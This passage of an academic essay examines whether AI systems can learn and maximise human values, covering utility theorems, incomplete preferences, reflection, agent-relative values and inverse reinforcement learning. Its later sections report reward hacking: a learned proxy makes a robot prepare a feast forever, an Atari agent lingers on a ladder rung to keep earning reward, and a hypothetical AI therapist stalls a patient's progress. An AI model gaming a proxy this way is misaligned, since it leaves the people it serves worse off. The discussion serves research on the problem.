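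*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a different test, in which a utility function is informative only if it describes the behaviour more briefly than an account of the mechanism would. "It twitches" is already as short as any utility function for the twitching robot, so the function adds nothing. A utility function for Maria partly passes the test, because "she wants her father to be well" predicts many of her actions, including what she would do in an emergency that has never happened. But human values are complicated, and a function that also covered her mother's pot, her sense of fairness and the cycle over dinners might be no shorter than a description of Maria.

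Other critics of Shah argue that the empty functions are possible but unlikely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure on agents to have goals. Evolution plausibly put similar pressure on people, since an animal that liked running in circles for its own sake would have starved. But this is a claim about how people evolved, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. The pressure would also have been strong on preferences about food and danger but weak on preferences about many of the things people now care about, where inconsistency does them little harm.

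### Gaps in preferences

The axiom that matters most here is completeness, the requirement that for any two dishes, Maria either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Decision theorists have doubted this axiom from the start, though it seems harmless because she has to cook something tonight. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage, who extended the theorem to cases where the probabilities aren't given, discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from having no preference. Savage, Robert Aumann and others argued against treating completeness as a requirement of rationality.

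Slightly improving one of two options can show whether a person is indifferent between them or has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The album's owner may have no preference between the two, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. In that case she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

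The philosopher Joseph Raz took this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. On either account, the album's owner would lack the complete ranking that the theorem requires.

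One reply is that she does have a complete ranking but doesn't know it. Perhaps the egg is worth slightly less to her than the album, by more than a dollar, and she can't tell. That would help the proposal, since a clever enough learner might discover the ranking for her. But something about her would have to make the hidden ranking correct, and if she is still undecided after learning everything relevant about the egg and the album, it is hard to say what that could be.

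Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. A man can be a borderline case of baldness, and one more hair won't change that. It may likewise be indeterminate whether the egg is better than the album, and adding a dollar may not settle it. On this view, we could make her preferences precise in many ways, each giving a complete ranking, and nothing favours one over the rest. Her preferences may therefore still count as complete, because every precise version of them is, but the robot has no single utility function to learn.

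Chang also described a money pump against gaps, which Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses as part of a defence of all four axioms. The owner starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She ends up with something strictly worse than what she started with.

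Thornley answers with a simple rule: never choose an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. The owner turned down the egg when she took the album, so she now refuses the egg minus a dollar. She isn't acting against her preferences, because she never preferred the reduced egg to the album. He argues that the rule protects her from every pump of this kind. He also argues that following it will never require her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades are coming and she can foresee her own choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen has since formalised the idea as a rule for sequences of choices. Thornley's reply also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

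Some critics say that an owner who follows the rule has simply changed her preferences, since after giving up the egg she always chooses the album over the reduced egg. But if someone had offered her those two at the outset, she might have taken either, so her choice depends on what she has already refused. A related suggestion is that she behaves as if she had picked a utility function at random before the trading began and followed it to the end. Even if she does, this doesn't help the proposal much, because a robot can't learn her true function from a random draw.

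Gaps do cause trouble elsewhere. The usual way to represent them is with a set of utility functions, where a person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, even when one of them comes with an extra penny. She can either take a gamble with an even chance of two apples or two oranges, or get one of each and pay a penny. Every function in her set gives the gamble the higher expected utility, because on average it provides an apple and an orange and costs nothing. So she prefers the gamble, although she doesn't prefer either two apples or two oranges to one of each minus a penny. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that anyone with enough gaps must accept preferences like this or abandon independence.

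That is a real drawback, and it may persuade some people to fill the gaps in their preferences. But it doesn't determine how they should fill them, and a person might reasonably put up with an odd preference about fruit rather than invent an exchange rate between eggs and albums.

### Would reflection make preferences coherent?

A defender of Premise 2 can accept all this about people's present preferences. Maria would probably give up her cyclic preferences over dinners if she thought about them for an hour. Perhaps the robot should learn the preferences she would have after thinking properly, and these would form a utility function even though her present ones don't.

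This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which aims for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. "Coherent" means that these extrapolated wishes support one another rather than conflict. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis that a single person's values would converge to some utility function, given suitable time and resources for reflection. Yudkowsky's original version was stronger, with different people also converging on roughly the same values. The proposal could still work without convergence between people, but if each person's reflection had no definite result, the system would have nothing to compare between them.

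We have some reason to expect reflection to remove cycles, because a person who notices one usually wants to be rid of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests that a creature under pressure to become coherent will end up much as it started, only less conflicted. That doesn't determine how Maria would resolve her cycle of dinner preferences, because she could do so in three ways, each of which changes one preference and leaves her equally close to where she began. Gaps in her preferences might also remain after reflection, since someone who has thought hard about the egg and the album, and knows Thornley's rule, may see nothing to correct.

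A more serious objection is that the result may depend on the order in which a person encounters experiences and arguments. Suppose Maria is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. She reads an essay on what children owe their parents, and then the case for living her own life seems selfish. If she had read that case first, the essay might have seemed like an attempt to make daughters feel guilty. The argument she reads first affects how much she trusts the second. Even her mood that day could affect which argument persuades her, and the difference could grow as she builds later conclusions on earlier ones.

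Both versions of Maria might reach stable values, and each might approve of how she got there. So reflection could converge every time, but on different values. More computing power doesn't solve this, because someone must still decide which facts she hears first, how to make her think faster without making her a different person, and which changes of mind count as learning rather than manipulation.

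Defenders reply that the system should act only where the different paths agree. If every version of Maria wants her father to be free from pain, the system can work towards that. This policy is sensible, but its usefulness depends on how much the paths agree, and critics doubt that they agree on much. A system that follows it also has only a partial ranking of outcomes, which is less than the utility function the proposal requires.

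A bolder reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter, because there may be many futures that people would love, and picking one at random would be a very good result compared with the lives people lead now. Some defenders add that moderate reflection may give fairly stable results even if unlimited reflection doesn't, so the system should stop while its answers still make sense. These replies seem reasonable, but they change the aim from maximising a person's true values to finding something she would be glad of. They also depend on every endpoint of reflection being good, and the Maria who put her father in a home might not think that the Maria who kept him had reached a good one.

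### Having a utility function, reaching one and fitting one

The statement that people's values form a utility function is often used to make three different claims. The first is that people have a utility function now. If outcomes are simple things such as sums of money, the Allais choices show that this is false for many people. If outcomes are whole histories, the claim is true but uninformative, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. There may be a way of describing outcomes between these two that makes the claim both true and informative, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one, and preferential gaps would still be a problem.

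Another claim, still unsettled, is that people would have a utility function after reflection. Nobody has tested this, and money-pump arguments don't settle it, because a reflective person can avoid losses while still having gaps in her preferences. The weak form of the claim is that each course of reflection would end in some utility function, and the strong form is that they would all end in the same one. The strong form must be true for the system to find a person's values rather than help create them.

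The most modest claim is that it can be useful to fit a utility function to people's preferences, as economists often do. Psychologists have models that match experiments better, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains against losses. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* still argues for the simpler utility function, because no system could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences and a consistent approximation may be a reasonable compromise.

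Much depends on which inconsistencies the fitting removes. Another commenter there loves his children and likes chocolate, but says that at any given moment he is much more likely to be fed up with the children than with the chocolate. A method that gave the most weight to his steadiest preferences would get his values badly wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also objects that the comparisons developers use to train AI systems generally force people to pick one of two answers and don't let them say that the two are incomparable. A perfectly rational person with gaps in their preferences can then look like someone who makes random errors.

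It may help to treat a person as a group of parts, each with consistent preferences, and combine those preferences as if they were several people's wishes. Maria's cycle came from three such parts. If taste, health and ease each give 2 points to their favourite dish, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, stew gets 2 + 0 + 1, soup gets 1 + 2 + 0 and the omelette gets 0 + 1 + 2, so all three tie at 3. Whoever fits the utility function can make stew win by giving taste slightly more weight, or soup win by giving health slightly more. Choosing the winner this way is acceptable for a robot that only suggests dinners, because Maria will say if she wants something else. But if taste got the extra weight, a maximiser would cook stew every night because of a weight Maria never chose.

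## Whether valuing something means wanting as much of it as possible

Suppose the robot has somehow got past these difficulties and knows exactly what Maria values. Premise 2 also makes an ethical claim, that it is right to maximise those values. This is easy to accept for her father's pain, since less of it is better. But although Maria values keeping her promises, it doesn't follow that she wants the world to contain as many kept promises as possible.

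Brown (2011) points out in *Consequentialize This* that maximising the good is different from making as many good things as possible. One very good thing can be better than two moderately good ones, and good things can spoil each other in combination. The harder question is whether the right response to a value is always to bring about the best overall result.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

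The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting a value means acting so that the world as a whole realises it as fully as possible. Honouring it means realising it in one's own conduct, even if the world as a whole then realises it less. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, illustrates the difference with two pacifists. The one who honours non-violence will not fight, while the one who promotes it would fight a war that ended all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell, for example, both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

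*Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton, 2020) gives a similar choice about promises. Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's party at two o'clock and has hailed the last taxi. Two strangers, both heading for the other end of town, need it to keep promises just as important as hers. If Sylvia promotes promise-keeping, she gives them the taxi, so that one person breaks a promise instead of two. If she honours it, she takes the taxi herself. A rule that requires her to take it is a constraint, meaning that it forbids an act even when that act is the only way to stop other people from doing more of the same.

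Pettit thinks that honouring a value has a substantial drawback, though not a decisive one. Suppose Sylvia believes it is right for anyone in her position to keep a promise. In his view, this belief gives her a reason to prefer that each person keep theirs, and she satisfies that preference better by giving up the taxi. She can avoid this conclusion if "right" works like "prudent". A stranger can agree that saving money is prudent for Sylvia without having any reason to want her to save. Likewise, an act's being right for Sylvia would give a reason only to her. Many people who believe in constraints would readily accept this, but it is a problem for a machine that is supposed to adopt someone else's values.

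### Friendship and other goods

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses friendship to argue against the view that valuing something is only a matter of promoting it. He grants that someone who values friendship has reason to make friends and perhaps to encourage friendships among others. But above all she will be loyal to the friends she has, care about their interests and spend time with them. If she betrayed one friend to make several new ones, nobody would say this showed how much she valued friendship.

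In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka (2006) replies that a subtler kind of promotion can explain this. He thinks friendship consists largely in caring about the good things in a friend's life, which count for more from one's own point of view because of the shared history. He also holds that caring about a good is always worth less than the good itself. Suppose an afternoon's happiness for Maria's friend Rosa counts 8 from Maria's point of view, and a stranger's counts 4. Hurka suggests that an attitude might be worth a fixed fraction of its object, such as a quarter. Maria's concern for Rosa's afternoon is then worth 2, and one stranger's concern for another stranger's afternoon is worth 1. If Maria ruined Rosa's afternoon to bring about one such concern between strangers, she would lose 8 to gain 1.

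When nine such concerns are at stake, the total favours the other choice, and Hurka accepts that the priority of friends isn't absolute. He also allows constraints against lying to friends and cheating them that don't rest on values. So even if he is right that we should respond to the value of friendship only by promoting it, a full account of how a friend should behave may need something more.

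The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much, since people respond to what they value with love, respect, admiration and awe as well as desire. Maria loves her father, treasures her mother's pot and respects her neighbour's wish to be left alone. A utility function could still rank the outcomes in which she treats each of them well. But a learner that took valuing something to mean wanting more of it would see that she never visits the neighbour and wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about him.

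### Writing the promise into the outcome

Defenders of maximising have a general reply, which philosophers call consequentialising. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it has the best outcome. Brown quotes James Dreier's method for putting other moral views in this form, which is to count whatever features of an act a view treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the view forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

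Suppose every broken promise in Sylvia's case counts −1. Taking the taxi scores −2 and giving it up scores −1, so she should give it up, which the constraint was supposed to rule out. The outcomes therefore have to include who broke the promise. If Sylvia's own broken promise counts −5 and anyone else's counts −1, taking the taxi still scores −2 but giving it up scores −5, so she should keep her promise.

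With six strangers she would have to give way, which fits the view that a constraint yields when enough is at stake. For an absolute constraint, Dreier ranks outcomes first by whether she breaks a promise, and uses other considerations only to choose between outcomes that are equal in that respect. This violates the continuity axiom, because no gain could make up for even a tiny extra chance of breaking a promise. No utility function with ordinary numbers can represent such a ranking, so consequentialising an absolute rule doesn't produce the kind of function that the proposal needs.

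The −5 also belongs only to Sylvia, since each stranger's function would give the larger penalty to that stranger's own broken promise. A case from Mark Schroeder, which *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* discusses, shows why one shared ranking won't do. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing by killing someone himself. If none of them may kill, then killings by Jens and Franz must rank above a killing by Hans, and killings by Hans and Franz must rank above a killing by Jens. Fewer killings are also better than more. Together these give (with > for "is better than"):

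Jens alone > Jens and Franz > Hans alone > Hans and Franz > Jens alone

This is a cycle, like Maria's preferences over dinners. The usual solution is to treat value as agent-relative, so that an outcome is better or worse from a particular person's point of view.

The function may also have to refer to times. Hammerton imagines that Sylvia has promised to do something for César now, and something for Asha and for Beth next week, and that keeping her promise to César means breaking the other two. If she should minimise her own promise-breaking over time, she should break her promise to César. If she should minimise it at each moment, she should keep it. Under either rule, she should take the taxi in the original case, so watching her take it wouldn't show which rule she follows.

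### Views that resist

Brown argues that consequentialising has limits. On his definition, a moral view is consequentialist if exactly one ranking of possible worlds, complete and without circles, makes the right acts the ones that lead to a best available world. He proves that a view fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- People who face the same options may choose the same ones.
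- Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second stays wrong in every choice that includes both.

Constraints violate the first condition. The second condition rules out a strict rule against breaking promises, because under that rule Sylvia would do wrong whatever she did about César, Asha and Beth. Hammerton thinks this counts against the strict rule, which gives her no guidance when she needs it, and he concludes that constraints are really requirements to minimise one's own violations. One could object that Sylvia still wrongs César by breaking her promise to him. Hammerton answers that if she is to blame, it is for something she did earlier, such as making promises she couldn't keep.

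Satisficing views, which permit choosing an option that is good enough, violate the third condition. In Brown's example, an option is right if it provides at least 80 per cent of the well-being of every alternative. When the options provide 120, 100 and 80, the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking gives both verdicts, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

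One could try to save the method by letting the ranking vary from person to person, so that it covers pairs of a world and a person. Two runners in a race both want to win, for example, but a different event would achieve that goal for each. Brown replies that people's choices can never settle how a pair with Sylvia in it compares with a pair with a stranger in it, because neither of them ever chooses between the two. Many rankings therefore fit equally well, and none of them is *the* good that everyone ought to maximise. This does little harm if a machine serves only Sylvia, because her own part of the ranking is enough to guide her. It matters more if the machine serves many people, because it could know exactly how each of them ought to act and still not know how to weigh one person's broken promise against another's.

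*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes Brown's claim that constraints require abandoning a shared ranking. It treats "I kill", as Franz thinks it, as a different outcome from "Franz kills", even though both describe the same event. Only Franz, not Hans or Jens, ever has the first among his options. Everyone can then agree that outcomes of the form "I kill" are the worst, and the circle disappears. But the restored ranking includes some outcomes that are available to only one person.

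### What "I" means when a machine says it

Suppose one of Maria's values is "that I not lie". The robot could copy this value in several ways, and each gives it a different goal.

If the robot copies the words, "I" refers to the robot. It won't lie, but it may not care whether Maria does. If it copied "that my father be well" in the same way, its goal would be about nobody, since it has no father. If the robot replaces "I" with "Maria", it will try to stop her from lying, perhaps by lying itself. For example, when the neighbour comes round with a question she would answer untruthfully, the robot can tell him that she is out. If it replaces "I" with "anyone", it will tell one lie to prevent two. Of all these things, Maria's own value would lead her only to refuse to lie herself.

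The designers may well want an honest robot that also cares about Maria's father. They can build one by keeping "I" in the value about honesty and using Maria's name in the value about her father. But they have to make this choice for each value, even if they know exactly what Maria values. If Pettit is correct that "right" works like "prudent" for anyone who honours a value, the robot could agree with Maria about everything that is right for her and still have no reason of its own to want it done. On Hurka's account, Rosa's happiness counts for more with Maria because of a history that the robot hasn't shared. References to time cause the same problem. If a robot learns on Monday that Maria cares about the promises due now, it must either go on caring about Monday's promises or change its goal each day.

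The problem would go away if all of Maria's values were neutral, meaning that they gave no particular person a special place. Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, treats neutrality as the defining feature of consequentialism. A rival definition counts any view on which people should promote some good, even one relative to each person. Maria and the robot could share neutral values without translating them, but she would have to give up her constraints and the idea that her own father has a special claim on her.

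Like Gabriel, Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, finds a maximising moral theory in reinforcement learning. Roff adds that an impartial version of this theory can't explain parents' duties to their children. But a machine that maximises need not be impartial, since its designers can penalise its own lies more heavily than other people's. Roff also suggests that designers look to constraints on what an AI does, which seems sound for values such as honesty. Recent formal work also distinguishes objectives over actions from objectives over outcomes.

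### Having enough

Some values seem to resist maximising only because people can have enough of them. Maria wants enough sleep and enough privacy, and beyond a certain point more does her no good. A limit like this is much easier to represent than a promise. Each hour of sleep can count 1 up to eight hours, and further hours can count nothing, so eight hours and nine hours both score 8. If the ninth hour would make Maria miss breakfast with her father, which is worth 1 to her, a maximiser wakes her after eight. The robot can also copy the value without confusion, because "Maria sleeps enough" means the same whoever says it.

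A satiable value is different from Brown's satisficing. Maria gains nothing from the ninth hour, whereas a satisficer may turn down a better option. A single fixed function can represent a satiable value but not satisficing.

The limit on the function does not, however, limit a maximiser's effort. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that Maria will sleep for eight hours and a 1 per cent chance that a noise will wake her after four. The expected score is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 4 = 7.96, so the robot would still give up anything worth less than 0.04 points to remove the risk. It might silence her father's radio every night, unless the function gives the radio enough weight. Roff's warning that a reinforcement learner will always seek more reward applies to the robot's total if it earns a fresh reward every night, though not to sleep on any one night.

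### How much of Premise 2 is left

Maximising suits values about how things go, such as Maria's father being free from pain or getting a good night's sleep, and the robot can share these values with her. A function may also represent her promises and loyalties, provided that her view of them meets Brown's second and third conditions, isn't absolute and has no gaps like those in the wedding album owner's view. But this function describes what *Maria* should do. It may be right for her to maximise it but not for anyone else, and the proposal works only if it is right for a machine to do so.

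A narrower version of the proposal could copy only the values that the machine can share, and leave the machine's conduct to separate rules. Maria probably has views about those rules too. She may want the robot never to lie to her, even about a surprise party, although she would happily tell such a lie herself. A value learner could try to discover these preferences, but they are about how a robot in her house should behave and may differ a good deal from the standards she sets for herself.

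## Learning people's ends from what they do

Premise 3 is that a system can learn what people value. Maria has never written her values down, so the robot's main evidence is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for using this evidence, searches for a reward function that would explain what she does.

The simplest version assumes that Maria always picks the best available option. Many reward functions will then fit what she does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. If she were fully rational, the robot could remove the harmful part of this ambiguity by setting her a series of well-chosen tasks. It still couldn't tell her reward function from one with every number doubled, but this is harmless because both recommend the same actions.

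Since people make mistakes, most methods allow for noise in their choices. They assume that Maria chooses an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. On evenings when soup is worth 7 to her and stew 6.4, she heats soup about 65 per cent of the time. The robot can work backwards from that frequency to the difference in value of 0.6.

A learner that treats all error as noise goes wrong when a person's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose Maria wants to ring her sister every Sunday but forgets nine weeks in ten. The learner will infer that she prefers not ringing, by about 2.2 points. To do better, it would have to account for her forgetting, but her behaviour would look the same if she were avoiding her sister.

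### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and lapses. The robot sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

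Suppose Maria heats the soup when she could have made stew. At least three pairs fit:

| How Maria chooses | Reward for soup | Reward for stew | What she makes | What the robot should make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the dish with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Soup | Soup |
| She picks the dish with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Soup | Stew |
| She heats soup by reflex, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Soup | Either |

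Watching Maria for longer doesn't help, because all three kinds of explanation remain possible even if the robot can already predict what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. The robot can't solve this by choosing a cautious policy either, because for every policy, some reward function that fits Maria's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

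### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

An obvious reply is that the second and third explanations are contrived, and a sensible learner would prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any pair that fits Maria is enough to reproduce her behaviour, since one can run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. But a few more lines can turn that program into a useless explanation. One way is to add "do this whatever the rewards are" and set every reward to zero. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, much like the empty utility function that Shah built for the twitching robot. Both explanations are therefore about as short as any pair that fits her can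 be.

Even if the shortest program for Maria's behaviour uses her real values, the few extra lines can run that program and keep only its output.

The perverse explanation is also hardly any longer than the correct one, because it only adds a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. A perverse Maria would be just as clever as the ordinary one, because she has to work out which dish is best in order to avoid it.

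The correct pair is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify how far each of her choices departs from what she wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include the size of this effect for each kind of purchase. We can't get those figures from her behaviour alone, because it shows what she paid but not what she would have paid without the bias.

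The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it, and labels it a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which nobody has. The other steps also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

### What modest assumptions take for granted

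People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They hope that a machine given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

Some researchers build a particular bias into their model of the person, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer its strength along with the person's preferences. Others start with a planner that is rational apart from noise and let it adapt to the data. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports earlier findings that a more accurate model of the person leads to better reward learning. It also raises the possibility that some kinds of irrationality leave behaviour ambiguous however good the model is.

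Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find a limit of this kind for people who don't discount future rewards exponentially. Inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about their rewards to identify the right policy. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay matter most. Suppose Maria divides each reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. She prefers 7 points tonight to 10 tomorrow, because the 10 shrinks to 5. But a month before the same choice, she prefers the 10, which is then worth 0.31 to her, against 0.23 for the 7. So she plans to wait for the 10, then takes the 7 when the day comes.

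Even where the method works, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose Maria checks the gas three times before bed. We could infer that she would like to stop if our model of her includes compulsive habits, but otherwise we would infer that she cares a great deal about fire. The Allais choices raise the same difficulty. When Slovic and Tversky studied these choices in 1974, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a mistake normative for this reason. A designer who makes them is taking a position on what is good for Maria that her behaviour can't confirm.

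### Mistaking value for reward

A learner that correctly accounts for Maria's mistakes still has to tell her ends from her means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

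The paper states the problem in terms of a state's reward, r, and its value, V, which come apart as they did for Maria's full fridge. Here V assumes that the system acts as well as possible from then on, and it measures the result against the best long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c (which is positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight that the proxy puts on value.

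One might expect this to do little harm. A system that earned something for reaching useful states would presumably follow the path that a person would take. Marklund and colleagues refute this with an example that has three states, which we can picture as a family feast at Maria's house:

- The common state is an ordinary day, with a reward of 0. If the robot tries to arrange a feast, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the family agrees on a date.
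- The instrumental state is a day of preparation. The kitchen is a mess, so the reward is −1. The robot can go on to the feast or spend another day preparing.
- The terminal state is the feast, with a reward of 100. Ordinary days follow.

A full round takes 102 days on average: 100 ordinary days, one preparation day and one feast day. It earns 99 points, or 0.97 a day, and no policy does better.

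Suppose the robot now has a proxy that is right about ordinary days and feasts but assigns 5 to a day of preparation. Under this proxy, holding feasts earns 105 points every 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while preparing for ever earns 5 a day. A maximiser will therefore keep preparing and never serve the meal. Maria truly gets −1 every day, the worst possible result in this example.

The robot can get stuck with a much smaller error. With these numbers, it does so if the proxy assigns preparation more than about 0.99. The degree of conflation can also be small, because preparation is so valuable. A robot that is already preparing has avoided an average wait of 100 days, each worth 0.97, so its position is worth 97 more than an ordinary day. After rescaling, a proxy with β of about 0.06 gives preparation the 5 points in the example, and any β above roughly 0.02 leads to endless preparation.

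The paper's first theorem shows that with any degree of conflation β, however small, the maximiser does as badly as possible if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

### How ordinary training data produces the error

Learning from people may not prevent such a proxy. In the common method that Christiano and others popularised in 2017, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that she adds up the rewards within each clip and picks the higher total, with some random error. But people also care about where a clip is heading, so Marklund and colleagues consider a person who adds the value of each clip's final state to its total.

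Suppose Maria compares two clips that both begin on an ordinary day. One ends in another ordinary day and the other in preparation. The first day is the same in both, so her choice depends on the difference in value. That difference is 97, so she picks preparation almost every time. The method has no term for value and treats the whole difference as reward.

Next she compares two clips that begin during preparation, one leading to the feast and the other to more preparation. The feast was only a day away anyway, so the difference in value is about 2, and she picks the feast about 88 per cent of the time. The method infers rewards of 0 for an ordinary day, 97 for preparation and 99 for the feast. Maria chose sensibly throughout, but a robot that maximises these rewards will never finish preparing.

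The second theorem generalises this result. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if each comparison is between single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states. In the feast example, this leads to the worst result whenever the feast is worth more than about 1.01, which is almost every case in which it is worth holding. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

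A rough estimate of the gap between preparation and an ordinary day would do the same damage. Data is always limited, so nobody could measure a gap of 97 from choices that almost never go the other way. But the robot would still prepare for ever if the method put the gap at only 5.

Something similar happened in a 2018 study, discussed by Marklund and colleagues, in which Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

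Marklund and colleagues note that their first theorem applies only to the three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and where some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. In their example, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder receives proxy reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and nothing more once the patient is cured, so it never moves on to longer periods. The risk is lower for some other goals. Maria's father can be healthy every day, so the robot has less to gain by prolonging the steps that lead to his health.

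Designers can sometimes reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this, essentially by adding reward when value increases and subtracting it when value decreases. In the feast example, the robot would then get no reward for staying in preparation. This requires the designer to know which part of the signal is progress and which part is the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes how to find out by learning the reward and value functions together from choices, using a model in which people look ahead. That seems the right kind of fix, but the model has to be accurate. Maria's choices depend on what she expects to happen, so a learner that misjudges her expectations will still mistake some of her means for ends. The learner also has to work out how she describes the situation to herself, because she may attach rewards to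 features that the robot doesn't represent.

### How much communication agreement takes

A machine that serves many people has to gather information from all of them. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this could require. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which scores states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with a probability above some chosen level, the scores any two of them expect on every objective are within a margin ε of each other.

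Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Ten times as many objectives require ten times as much communication, and ten times as many agents require a hundred times as much. No amount of intelligence avoids this cost, because the proof allows the agents unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set. The bound alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. For Maria and her robot, N is only 2, and even for large groups the bound becomes prohibitively large only if the number of objectives is enormous, such as one for every state of a complicated world.

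The results are much worse for agents with limited computing power, who must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. With two such agents, one objective and a very loose standard of agreement, Nayebi's procedure could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper limit on the steps one procedure might take, and a faster procedure may exist. But Nayebi also proves a minimum for procedures of this type. If two agents' beliefs differ by one part in a million, perhaps about a rare disaster, they may need on the order of a million samples before they exchange their first message.

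These bounds assume that the agents update their beliefs rationally and don't misreport them. They also assume that everyone uses the same scoring function for each objective and can apply it to any state. The agents disagree only about which state the world is in, so the bounds describe how hard it is to agree on facts once the objectives exist. Those facts could include what people want, but the agents would still need an agreed way to turn them into a score, which is difficult to get from inverse reinforcement learning.

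The 2025 paper *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that systems trained on human feedback face a related conflict. In its account, no such system can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, remain practical to train, and stay reliable under attack or in new conditions.

### What language models already know

A robot today can start with a large language model, which can explain that people often eat vegetables for their health, that a woman who forgets to ring her sister may still love her, and that preparing a feast is pointless if nobody gets to eat it. This makes Premise 3 look much easier to satisfy than it did when researchers imagined a machine that learned only by watching people.

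The training text helps because it is full of people's judgements about one another's motives and mistakes. A model trained on it can learn the shared assumptions that nobody has managed to write out as a theory of human error. Better prediction can't be what helps, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the robot can predict Maria perfectly.

Using those judgements still requires assuming that people are mostly right in what they write about themselves and others. Formally, writing is just more behaviour, so a perverse enough planner could explain it too. But this assumption is much easier to accept than a complete list of biases, and people rely on it whenever they ask each other what they want. Speech is also an efficient source of evidence. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes, it is easier to say that you would like coffee every morning at eight than to make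 it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

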